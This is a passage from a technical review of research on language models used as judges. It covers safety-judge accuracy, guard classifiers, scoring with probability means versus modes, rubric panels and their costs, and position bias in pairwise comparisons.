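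| Ministral 3 8B | 19 | 8 | 0.187 | 0.12 | 0.434 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 163 | 105 | 0.165 | 0.58 | 0.296 | 0.65 |

The three judges have similar mean errors on StrongREJECT, but Qwen answered "no" for nearly every response and identified only 10 of the 291 compliant ones. Its verdicts were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a rule that always answers "no". Mean error doesn't reveal this because most of the StrongREJECT responses were not compliant. On HarmBench, where nearly half were, the same tendency to answer "no" more than doubles the error.

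F1 exposes the habit on both benchmarks because it gives no credit for a correct "no". But it rewards the opposite habit. Always answering "yes" would get an F1 of 0.35 on StrongREJECT and 0.62 on HarmBench, which is almost as high as Gemma's. Kappa corrects for both habits. Gemma's kappa, computed from the published counts, is 0.48 on StrongREJECT and 0.41 on HarmBench, while Qwen's is 0.04 and about zero, respectively.

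Gemma made a different kind of mistake, labelling 13 of 34 generic refusals as compliance on a separate set of responses, while the other two models mislabelled at most one. So a small judge can fail even on the easiest of the three questions. An evaluation team should therefore check its judge on plain refusals before using it for harder questions.

Davis and colleagues tested whether a procedure with more steps would reduce these errors, but they did not test a thinking mode. The model first reads only the response and writes the request that the response would answer. It then makes five separate comparisons, each time deciding whether this reconstructed request, a similar decoy or neither asks for the same thing as the original request. F1 rose to between 0.61 and 0.69 on StrongREJECT and between 0.54 and 0.79 on HarmBench, though Ministral still found only 104 of HarmBench's 270 compliant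 responses. The procedure can therefore help small judges, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the intermediate text and how much from the far more detailed instructions.

### What a written policy adds

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two responses. In its Safety category, the better response is sometimes a refusal and sometimes a helpful answer to a request that only sounds dangerous. The models judged every pair in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

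| Setup | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Computation for the 4B model (direct = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71.6% | 84.2% | 1.00 |
| Thinking | 71.7% | 87.7% | 1.50 |
| Direct, with a reference answer | 67.9% | 90.0% | 1.24 |
| Direct, with seven worked examples | 79.8% | 91.7% | 7.62 |
| Direct, with a written rubric | 84.5% | 95.3% | 1.26 |

Thinking raised the 4B model's score by 3.5 points and did not raise the 1.7B model's, although it helped both much more on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. In a separate breakdown of the 4B model's Safety verdicts, thinking changed 6.2% from wrong to right and 2.7% from right to wrong. The rubric raised scores by 11 to 13 points and used less computation than thinking. It did not help the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which scored 48% with or without thinking and 44% with the rubric.

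A policy might help more than reasoning here because reasoning can help a judge work out what follows from the information it has, but can't supply a rule that someone else chose. For example, some internet forums allow mild swearing and others don't, so a moderator who hasn't seen the rules has to guess whether "damn" is allowed, however long they think about it. Jayarao and colleagues give a similar explanation, describing safety evaluation as a policy-driven task. Their rubrics spell out what makes a good refusal and which failures to penalize.

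But these rubrics gave away much of the answer. The researchers wrote a separate one for each subset of the benchmark, and each one states whether the correct behaviour is to refuse or to respond. The judge no longer had to decide whether the request was harmful, and could often just check which response refused. In normal use, nobody has sorted the requests this way beforehand, so a general safety policy would probably score well below 95.3%. The paper also reports no result for a rubric combined with reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a judge that has the policy still gains from reasoning.

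### Classifiers trained to reason

Many services use a safety classifier, or guard, to screen requests and responses. GuardReasoner, released in 2025, writes out its reasoning before it decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response refused and whether the response is harmful. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner on WildGuardTest, which has labels for all three. Its F1 scores, out of 100, were 87.8 for refusals, 87.6 for harmful requests and 76.4 for harmful responses.

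Refusals can look even easier to recognise when the comparison mixes datasets. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that another guard, Roblox Guard 1.0, has an overall F1 score of 89.6 on refusals and 79.9 on harmful requests. On WildGuardTest alone, the scores are 88.4 and 85.3, so much of the gap comes from the harder datasets used for harmful requests.

To find out what the reasoning contributes, Na trained two versions of the same base model on the same 127,465 examples. One learned to write GuardReasoner's reasoning followed by the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. These are average F1 scores over the three tasks, from three training runs each:

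| Base model | Reasoning, then verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | 72.97 | 80.02 |

The Llama result is more informative than the T5 gap, which Na gives less weight because models of that type may be prone to compounding their own errors as they generate text. The published GuardReasoner-1B, which had an extra stage of training, scored 82.05. A 395-million-parameter model that outputs only labels scored 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation, but it has a newer design, so this last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

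*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar near-tie on harmful responses. A 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label averaged 77.3, while two versions of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard averaged 76.6 and 77.1. These averages depend on the mix of data, because the label-only guard led on the two largest text datasets and the reasoning guards were slightly ahead on three smaller ones.

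Na argues that reasoning makes so little difference because the guard's verdict is already settled before it starts to write. When the guard generated its reasoning again several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs. This is weak evidence, because reasoning that did determine the verdict could also lead to the same one each time. A second test gives better evidence. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state found the same confidence in "harmful", about 0.67, near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

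Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that the verdict can change as a model reasons. They cut the reasoning off after each token and read the probability of "unsafe". For one harmless input it climbed from 9% to 99%, and it also rose on average across all the false alarms. False alarms end with a high probability by definition, so this doesn't show that reasoning does more harm than good. They also found that reasoning tended to raise overall accuracy, both for guards trained on safety data and for general models that were only prompted. Na's result may therefore not extend to larger models or to ones without special training. It may not extend to complicated policies either. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy takes several steps to apply or requires looking something up, and the standard benchmarks contain few such cases.

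### Few false alarms

Average accuracy is often the wrong measure for a guard, because most messages are harmless and even a modest false-alarm rate blocks many legitimate users. Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter guard whose reasoning version, at its default threshold, caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At that rate, a service with a million safe messages a day would have 153,000 false alarms daily.

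When the threshold was raised until the guard flagged only 1% of safe texts, the version with reasoning caught 13.8% of the unsafe ones and the version without reasoning caught 40.0%. Na found a similar gap at the same 1% rate, where GuardReasoner-1B caught 10.1% of unsafe texts and the small label-only model caught 44.8%.

This happens because once a guard has written an argument that a text is unsafe, its verdict mostly repeats that conclusion, with a probability close to 1. False alarms then score nearly the same as correct alarms, so a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the unsafe texts. Without reasoning, more of the false alarms get middling scores, so a threshold can exclude them and keep more of the unsafe texts. Asking the model to state its confidence in words doesn't solve this, because on several datasets stated confidence caught no unsafe texts at the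 1% limit.

Chegini and colleagues found that combining the direct score with the score given after reasoning kept most of the advantages of each. The model must still reason about every message, so a service that mainly needs to keep false alarms low is better off using the direct score alone.

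## Are ratings and rubric scores better with or without reasoning?

Reasoning can remove detail from ratings, as it does from the scores of safety guards. A judge that rates a response without reasoning spreads its probability over several scores, and this spread contains information about quality that a single score leaves out. If the user takes the whole distribution into account, direct ratings of overall quality are therefore often as good as reasoned ones, and with small models much better. The best evidence for this comes from models released in 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch tested models released in 2026 at different levels of reasoning effort, but never with reasoning switched off. Extra effort changed the models' rubric scores very little.

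### The mode and the mean

Suppose a judge rates two responses on a scale from 1 to 9. For response A, it gives a 7 a probability of 55% and an 8 a probability of 45%. For response B, it gives a 7 a probability of 60% and a 6 a probability of 40%. The most likely score, called the mode, is 7 for both, so the responses tie. The means differ:

$$\text{A: } 0.55 \times 7 + 0.45 \times 8 = 7.45 \qquad \text{B: } 0.60 \times 7 + 0.40 \times 6 = 6.6$$

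Suppose a judge's most probable score is 7 for both A and B, but the rest of its probability is on higher scores for A and lower scores for B. The mean score sensibly ranks A above B. If the judge writes out only its most probable score, it gives both a 7 and the difference is lost.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared scoring with and without reasoning on a 1–9 scale. They used 2,985 pairs of responses from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench, keeping only the MT-Bench pairs on which all the human raters agreed. The judges were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and three open models from the same year with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge scored the two responses either separately or in the same prompt, and earned a point if the better response got the higher score or half a point for a tie. In a third setup,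 the judge named the better response without scoring either.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and set of pairs. Most of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored the RewardBench responses one at a time without reasoning, its modes tied on 17% of pairs. On those pairs, the mean favoured the better response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking the ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points. Accuracy rose by 4 points, from 84% to 88%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

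A finer scale is not a good substitute for the mean. With 99 levels in place of 9, GPT-4o's modes still tied on 20% of the pairs and Llama's on 24%. Rounding the mean to a whole number loses most of the benefit because it brings back the ties. GPT-4o's accuracy with rounded means was 85.2%. When Wang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for the chance of a low score, results improved on the plain mean by only about half a point.

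### How reasoning narrows the distribution

Each judge rated the responses both directly and after writing a brief explanation. These are the accuracies on RewardBench when it scored one response at a time:

| Judge | Mode, reasoned | Mode, direct | Mean, reasoned | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
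| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when they used the mode and 6.5 points when they used the mean. With the mean, direct verdicts were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases across both ways of scoring and both benchmarks.

Most of that advantage comes from the small models. For GPT-4o, the direct mean was only 0.6 points ahead on RewardBench and was 0.4 points behind on MT-Bench. With the mode, GPT-4o did about a point better on both benchmarks when it reasoned. So for a capable model, direct ratings are cheaper and about as accurate as ratings with reasoning, but only if the mean is available.

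Reasoning helps the mean less because it narrows the distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the spread as a standard deviation. GPT-4o's average spread on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the 1–9 scale. With so little spread, the mean is close to the mode.

To see why this happens, take a judge that is undecided between a 7 and an 8. In one run it might write that the response is thorough but misses an exception, and then put nearly all its probability on 7. In another run it might write that the response misses an exception but is otherwise thorough, and settle on 8. Each run looks confident, although the judge as a whole is no more certain than before. A standard identity in statistics separates the two kinds of variation. If $S$ is the score and $R$ is the written reasoning,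 then

$$\text{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(S \mid R)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R])$$

The first term is the average spread in the score that remains after the judge has written its reasoning, and the second is how much the average score changes from one piece of reasoning to another. The token probabilities at the end of a single run don't measure the second term. A user can estimate it by having the judge reason several times and averaging the scores, but this repeats the part of the judgment that takes the most compute.

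A narrow distribution helps if the reasoning has found the right answer. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work where the same sharpening improved results on numerical problems. But a response rarely has one correct quality score, so a distribution split between 7 and 8 may accurately reflect its quality. Reasoning also seems to matter more when judges choose the better of two responses than when they score them, since it improved all three small models' choices.

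### Ties, unstable ratings and hidden probabilities

Later work on larger models confirms that written ratings are a crude measure. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (September 2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had twelve open judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters rate one preferred and one rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts. Each judge rated every response ten times, with some randomness in its output. The most stable judges gave their most common rating for a response only 70–80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40–50% of the time.

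The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, and some judges gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. This produced many ties. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave both responses the same rating on 42% of pairs when using a five-point scale and on 27% when using a ten-point scale.

When Girrbach and colleagues used the probability-weighted mean instead, average accuracy on pairs was equal to or up to 5 points higher than with ordinary ten-point ratings. They broke ties in the ordinary ratings at random, which kept the comparison fair. But the two methods' scores correlated about equally well with ratings from humans or GPT-4. The mean is therefore most useful for comparing responses, as when a developer wants the best of many candidates. The study confirms the mean's advantage on newer models but does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

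They also asked the model whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score. These scores worked for comparing responses but correlated less well with individual ratings, because most were close to 0 or 1.

The mean can also fail, as it did with Prometheus-2-7B. This model gained more from direct scoring than any other judge in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but it failed completely with the prompts of Girrbach and colleagues because it didn't follow the instruction to return only a rating. An average over the permitted numbers means little if most of a model's probability is on words instead. This is easy to check on a few responses before relying on the scores.

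Calculating the mean also requires the token probabilities, which a hosted service may hide or give only for the few most likely tokens. The user then has to estimate the mean by averaging several direct ratings of the same response. For each of responses A and B in the example above, a single sampled rating has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.16. The gap between their means is 0.85, nearly four times the standard error of the difference, so ten ratings of each would almost always put them in the right order, though a closer pair would need more.

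The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, should be 1 when repeated ratings are averaged. At a temperature of 0, the model gives its most likely score every time, so the average is that same score. Ten direct ratings can still cost less than one reasoned rating because each needs only one or two output tokens, although the service may charge for reading the prompt each time.

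### Judges trained to reason

A brief explanation from GPT-4o is a weak form of reasoning by current standards. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to reason at length, each with a similar model without that training. The models rated summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency with the article, relevance and fluency. They also listed the errors in translations and how serious each one was, and a formula turned each list into a score.

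For summaries, the measure is Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For translations, it is the ordinary correlation with human scores. In each cell, the reasoning model comes first:

| Reasoning model / counterpart | Summaries (SummEval) | Summaries (Eval4NLP) | English–German translations |
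|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.583 / 0.630 | 0.364 / 0.490 |
| R1-Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.556 / 0.624 | 0.421 / 0.590 |
| R1-Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.564 / 0.619 | 0.388 / 0.521 |
| R1-Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.368 / 0.488 | 0.310 / 0.476 |
| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.644 / 0.634 | 0.577 / 0.410 |

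The reasoning model did worse in all four DeepSeek comparisons. OpenAI's o3-mini did about as well as its non-reasoning counterpart at judging summaries and much better at judging English–German translations. It was also better on Chinese–English translations, but slightly worse on Hebrew–English ones.

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to o3-mini's summary ratings, which scored 0.335 at low effort and 0.337 at high. On English–German translations, its correlation rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.577 at high. One plausible reason is that searching a translation for errors takes more work than giving a summary an overall rating. If so, reasoning should also help a judge check whether a summary is consistent with its article, which requires comparing the claims one by one, but the evidence for this is mixed. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3 on consistency (0.565 against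 0.331), and R1-Qwen 32B also beat its counterpart, but the other three reasoning models, including o3-mini, did worse than theirs.

These comparisons show that training a model to reason doesn't reliably make it a better rater, and may make it worse. They don't show how well a model rates when it gives a score straight away. The summary prompts asked for an explanation as well as a score, so the models without reasoning training may also have written something before rating. The paired models differ in other ways too, and Larionov and colleagues only presume that GPT-4o-mini is the right counterpart for o3-mini. Some evidence does favor reasoning models, since the reasoning version of Phi-4 rated conversations much better than plain Phi-4 in SLMJury.

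### Changing only the scale

The choice of scale can change a rating even when the judge reasons. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten reasoning models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521. Ten to 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The researchers combined the ten models with three prompts and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100) to make 120 judge designs for each task, and converted every score to the 1–7 scale.

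Averaged over a whole set of sentences, a typical design's ratings were close to the human ones, off by 0.07 points on sentiment and 0.16 on toxicity. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so the errors on individual sentences were larger. They averaged 0.37 points for sentiment, and for toxicity they averaged more than half a point in 83% of designs. The human raters also disagreed more about toxicity. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment.

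Changing only the scale shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Most of this shift came from the −3 to 3 scale, where judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the zero causes this because it suggests "neutral" but is the scale's midpoint. If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean "no toxicity", converting the rating to the 1 to 7 scale makes it a 4 instead of a 1. Longer prompts that explained the levels reduced the problem. When the −3 to 3 scale was excluded, toxicity judges that differed only in scale were 0.07 points apart on average.

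Finer scales were somewhat more accurate. The average error on individual sentences was 0.44 points with the 0–1 and 0–100 scales and 0.55 with the other two, although the −3 to 3 scale explains part of that gap. Changing the model shifted the average rating by up to 0.39 points on sentiment and 0.53 on toxicity, and no model was consistently the best. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from the human average by more than a third.

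Even the less accurate toxicity judges did much better than two widely used toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective API, which rated sentences 1.03 and 0.82 points too low. Since all ten judges reasoned, the study can't show whether direct ratings would have been just as good. It does show that a badly chosen scale can make judges less accurate even when they reason.

### Rubrics with many criteria

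In the largest recent comparison of rubric judges, Rao and Callison-Burch tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three reasoning judges in September and October 2026. The reasoning judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper and faster ranges. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of human-labeled texts, called panels. Two panels have only yes/no criteria, and the other seven mostly use scales with three to five levels.

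The last column gives the exact accuracy of a single human rater measured against the average of the others, where such a figure exists:

| Panel | Jev | Decider | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (yes/no) | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% | – |
| Health chatbot replies (yes/no) | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% | – |
| Learner essays | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
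| Single chatbot turns | 56.2% | 50.1% | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 48.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% | – |
| Long answers to questions | 68.7% | 69.5% | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |
| Replies based on a fact | 62.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Replies based on a persona | 56.4% | 57.8% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |

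Jev was clearly ahead of a reasoning judge in four of its 27 comparisons and clearly behind in four. Three of its leads were on the yes/no panels, and all four of its losses were on the graded ones. The Decider was ahead in eight and behind in five. So a model that writes no text usually did about as well as these reasoning judges, although the judges tended to make the same mistakes as Jev.

Two of the panels are weak evidence about which judge is best. On the long answers, a rule that checks only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer gets 68.1% right, and no judge did significantly better. The Decider's training data included HelpSteer2 labels, yet its 63.1% on that dataset is not significantly above the 60.0% from always giving the same rating. Jev's rubric scores on HelpSteer2 also correlate only weakly with the human ratings of overall helpfulness (rank correlation 0.20).

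The panels also compare the mean with the mode. Jev's Choice format, used in the table, gives the mode, while its Score format gives a rounded mean. Score was clearly more accurate on four of the seven graded panels and clearly worse on none. On single chatbot turns it reached 66.7%, against 56.2% for Choice. Averaging doesn't explain this difference, because rounding the mean of Choice's probabilities gave an accuracy of 55.4%, slightly lower than with the mode. The two formats produce different probabilities, perhaps because Score evaluates each level's description separately. For the Decider, Score was clearly better on two panels and clearly worse on two others. The mean's advantage in comparing responses therefore doesn't necessarily extend to predicting an exact level.

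### What the extra cost pays for

The reasoning judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, depending on which of the three judges and two decision models are compared and which of two ways the rubric was presented. When the models judged one criterion at a time, all 5,003 verdicts cost $0.06 with Jev, a decision model. The same verdicts cost $1.84 with Luna, $4.18 with DeepSeek and $20.59 with Gemini, the three reasoning judges.

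Reasoning accounts for only part of this difference. Gemini produced about 2.98 million reasoning tokens at $3.75 per million, so reasoning cost roughly $11.20 of its $20.59. Without reasoning, Gemini would still have cost about 150 times as much as Jev, because its price per input token is about 18 times as high and it processed the text and a long set of instructions again for every criterion.

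Giving a judge the whole rubric at once avoids that repetition. It reduced requests from 5,003 to 1,021 and lowered the bill by 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. The saving is smaller than the drop in requests because the judges still reasoned about each criterion and explained each verdict. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any panel, even though judging criteria separately is supposed to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on the others. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on the learner essays for both Luna and Gemini, and these were the only significant changes after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest losses were 5.3 points for Luna on the long answers and 4.5 for Gemini on HelpSteer2.

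Individual verdicts changed much more than the averages. Luna gave a different verdict on 24% of the items when it was given the whole rubric. But when the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a sample, 14% of its verdicts changed, so much of the apparent effect of the rubric format is ordinary variation between runs.

None of the three judges ran with reasoning off, so these panels compare reasoning models with decision models, not one model with and without reasoning. The closest test compares effort levels. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated all the single-criterion judgments at high effort, which was a step up from medium for Luna and Gemini but probably close to the default for DeepSeek.

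| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens, compared with default | 1.8 times | 3.0 times | 1.2 times |
| Change in accuracy over all panels | 0.0 points | +0.5 points | −0.4 points |
| Largest gain on a panel | +1.9 (HelpSteer2) | +2.5 (essays) | +5.0 (replies based on a fact) |
| Largest loss on a panel | −3.1 (long answers) | −2.3 (HelpSteer2) | −1.9 (essays) |

Of the 27 changes, 12 were gains and 15 were losses, and only Gemini's gain on the essays was significant after correction. Gemini's cost more than doubled. These results are good evidence against paying for high reasoning effort on rubrics like these, but weaker evidence about turning reasoning off, because the first few hundred tokens of reasoning could matter more than the next thousand.

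### The essays that judges marked too low

The learner essays were the hardest panel for most judges, and more reasoning barely helped. The panel has 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay on six traits, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion, with five levels per trait. Jev and the three reasoning judges matched the human level on 13–30% of the scores, while the two raters matched each other on 51%.

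Nearly all the errors were scores that were too low. This was true of 99.5% of Jev's errors and at least 96.9% of each reasoning judge's. The humans placed 36% of the scores in the top two levels, but none of these four judges placed more than about 4% there.

Yet the judges ranked the essays sensibly. Averaged over the six traits, Jev's rank correlation with the raters' average score was 0.48, about the same as the correlation between the two raters. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every score by one level, Jev's accuracy rose from 13.4% to 50.4%. They chose that shift on the same essays they tested it on, so the 50.4% is optimistic, but the increase shows that the judges differed from the raters mostly in how strictly they scored.

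The likely reason is that the raters applied a standard that isn't in the rubric. For grammar, level 3 means "some errors in grammar and usage" and level 4 means minimal errors. How many errors count as "some" depends on who is writing. The raters probably learned in training what to expect of teenagers learning English, whereas the judges had only the rubric text, which described level 5 as native-like. On grammar, the four judges matched the human level on 0.4% to 19% of essays, compared with 50% for a human rater. On cohesion, where the rubric lists features a reader can look for, such as transitional words, they matched it on 36% to 45%, close to the human figure of 45%.

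A model can't work out such a convention by thinking longer about the essay, because the essay doesn't contain it. High effort raised Gemini's accuracy from 29.8% to 32.3%, left Luna's almost unchanged and lowered DeepSeek's by 1.9 points. More expensive models from the same three companies scored between 20% and 28%.

The chatbot panels are a second example. Two of them rate how "engaging" a reply is with the same three-level rubric. In the conversations based on a persona, human raters gave the top level 59% of the time, and the judges scored the replies 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low. In the conversations based on a fact, the raters gave the top level only 35% of the time, and the judges were at most 0.3 levels too low. Since the rubric was the same, the raters seem to have judged each reply against the others in its set.

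This explanation is tentative because Rao and Callison-Burch reached it by studying the errors afterwards and did not test whether adding the missing conventions to the rubric would fix the scores. The Decider's results also cast doubt on it. The Decider read the same text without reasoning, yet matched the human level on 47% of the essay scores, or 51% with its Score format, and the researchers could not explain why.

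Rounding also explains part of the gap. The two raters' average fell halfway between levels for 47% of the scores, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. Rounding them down would raise Gemini's accuracy to 57.6% and Jev's to 29.1%. But even against the unrounded averages, Gemini's scores were half a level too low and those of the other three were about a full level too low. A teacher would need to check such scores against some hand-graded essays before using them to assign levels.

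## How much does reasoning help in choosing the better of two answers?

Reasoning often helps more with choosing between two answers than with rating one, because one of the answers may contain a mistake the judge can find by checking. Reasoning raised a small 2025 model's accuracy by 19 points on pairs of mathematics and code answers but by only one point on ordinary chat. It raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by about 9 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively wrong, and by about 2 points on an instruction-following benchmark.

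### Both orders, and four benchmarks

Many pairwise judges tend to favour the answer in one position, first or second, whatever it says. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, showed three small or inexpensive models 1,120 pairs in both orders, with ties allowed. Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. If a benchmark shows each pair in only one order, part of such a judge's score is due to luck.

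When researchers run both orders and count each one separately, a pair that the judge gets right both times earns full credit and a flipped pair earns half:

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \tfrac{1}{2} f$$

Here $r$ is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders and $f$ is the share on which it flips. A judge that is right in both orders on 70% of pairs and flips on 20% has an accuracy of 80%.

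Most of the evidence comes from four benchmarks:

- RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat contains everyday requests, and Chat Hard contains trickier ones, mostly taken from LLMBar. Safety covers refusals. Reasoning consists of 447 mathematics pairs and 984 coding pairs.
- RewardBench 2, its successor, sets one good response against three worse ones. Its 1,763 items cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A judge that picks one of the four at random scores 25%.
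- JudgeBench has 620 pairs. Half are college-level knowledge questions, and the rest are reasoning, mathematics and programming problems.
- LLMBar has 419 pairs that test whether a judge can tell which response follows the instructions. In its adversarial part, the wrong response looks better on the surface.

### Two studies with opposite titles

Jayarao and colleagues concluded from RewardBench that explicit reasoning makes better judges. Thinking added at most 3.5 points on Safety, but usually much more elsewhere. Each cell shows accuracy without thinking, then with it:

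| Category | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% |
| Reasoning | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy by an average of 10.5 points over the four categories. On a sample from a version of RewardBench in 23 languages, it raised the model's average from 75.6% to 84.5%, with a gain in every language. Combining several verdicts made without thinking took three times as much computation as a single verdict, which is more than thinking took. It raised the model's accuracy by at most 1.6 points in any category, evidently because the model made much the same mistakes each time.

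Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, arguing that a judge should reason only on some pairs. They also used Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. But the gains were concentrated in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions they were small, and accuracy sometimes fell. Zhang and colleagues therefore built an algorithm to select the pairs on which the judge should reason.

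The two sets of results largely agree. RewardBench's Reasoning category contains only mathematics and code, so the 19-point gain in the table is an example of what Zhang and colleagues found. On Chat and Safety, where they would expect little gain, the 4B model gained 1.0 and 3.5 points. Most of the 10.5-point average gain comes from two of the four categories, so the average makes the benefit look more general than it is. Jayarao and colleagues suggest turning thinking on only for hard cases.

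Chat Hard is the main exception to the rule that only mathematics and code benefit from reasoning. Most of its pairs involve neither, yet the 4B model gained almost 19 points there. Zhang and colleagues grouped these pairs with ordinary chat, which makes such a gain harder to see.

The studies also give different figures for how much more computation thinking takes, mostly because they counted different things. Jayarao and colleagues say that thinking less than doubles the computation, while Zhang and colleagues found that the 4B model used about six times as many tokens. The lower figure includes the computation needed to read the request and both responses, which is the same with or without thinking. For generated text alone, thinking took about four to seven times as much computation, according to the figures from Jayarao and colleagues. For someone who pays by the token, the higher ratio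 is usually closer to the increase in the bill, because providers tend to charge more for output than for input. GPT-5.6, for example, has a list price of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

Both studies compared long reasoning with a brief explanation, so their results don't show how much either would add to a bare verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked the judge for a short explanation even with thinking off. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, writing took up 16–23% of the 4B judge's computation with thinking off, far more than a single letter needs.

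### Flips and steady mistakes

Thinking can raise accuracy by making a judge less sensitive to the order of the answers or by correcting pairs that it gets wrong in both orders. Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4B model's verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Combining those figures with the accuracies gives only a rough breakdown of the two effects, because the swap test used a sample of 1,000 pairs from the whole benchmark.

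| Category and mode | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, thinking off | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Reasoning, thinking on | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| Chat Hard, thinking off | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| Chat Hard, thinking on | 69% | 20% | 11% |

On mathematics and code, about half of the gain from thinking came from the model changing its verdict less often when the two solutions were swapped. Without thinking, it often couldn't identify the correct solution, so its verdict depended on their order. It almost always chose the same solution in both orders when it used thinking.

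On Chat Hard, fewer flips explain only about a fifth of the gain. The rest came from pairs on which the model had preferred the worse response in both orders, as one would expect when pairs are designed to make the wrong response attractive. Averaging the verdicts from the two orders can't correct these errors, which limits what a judge can gain from seeing both.

### Cues that should not matter

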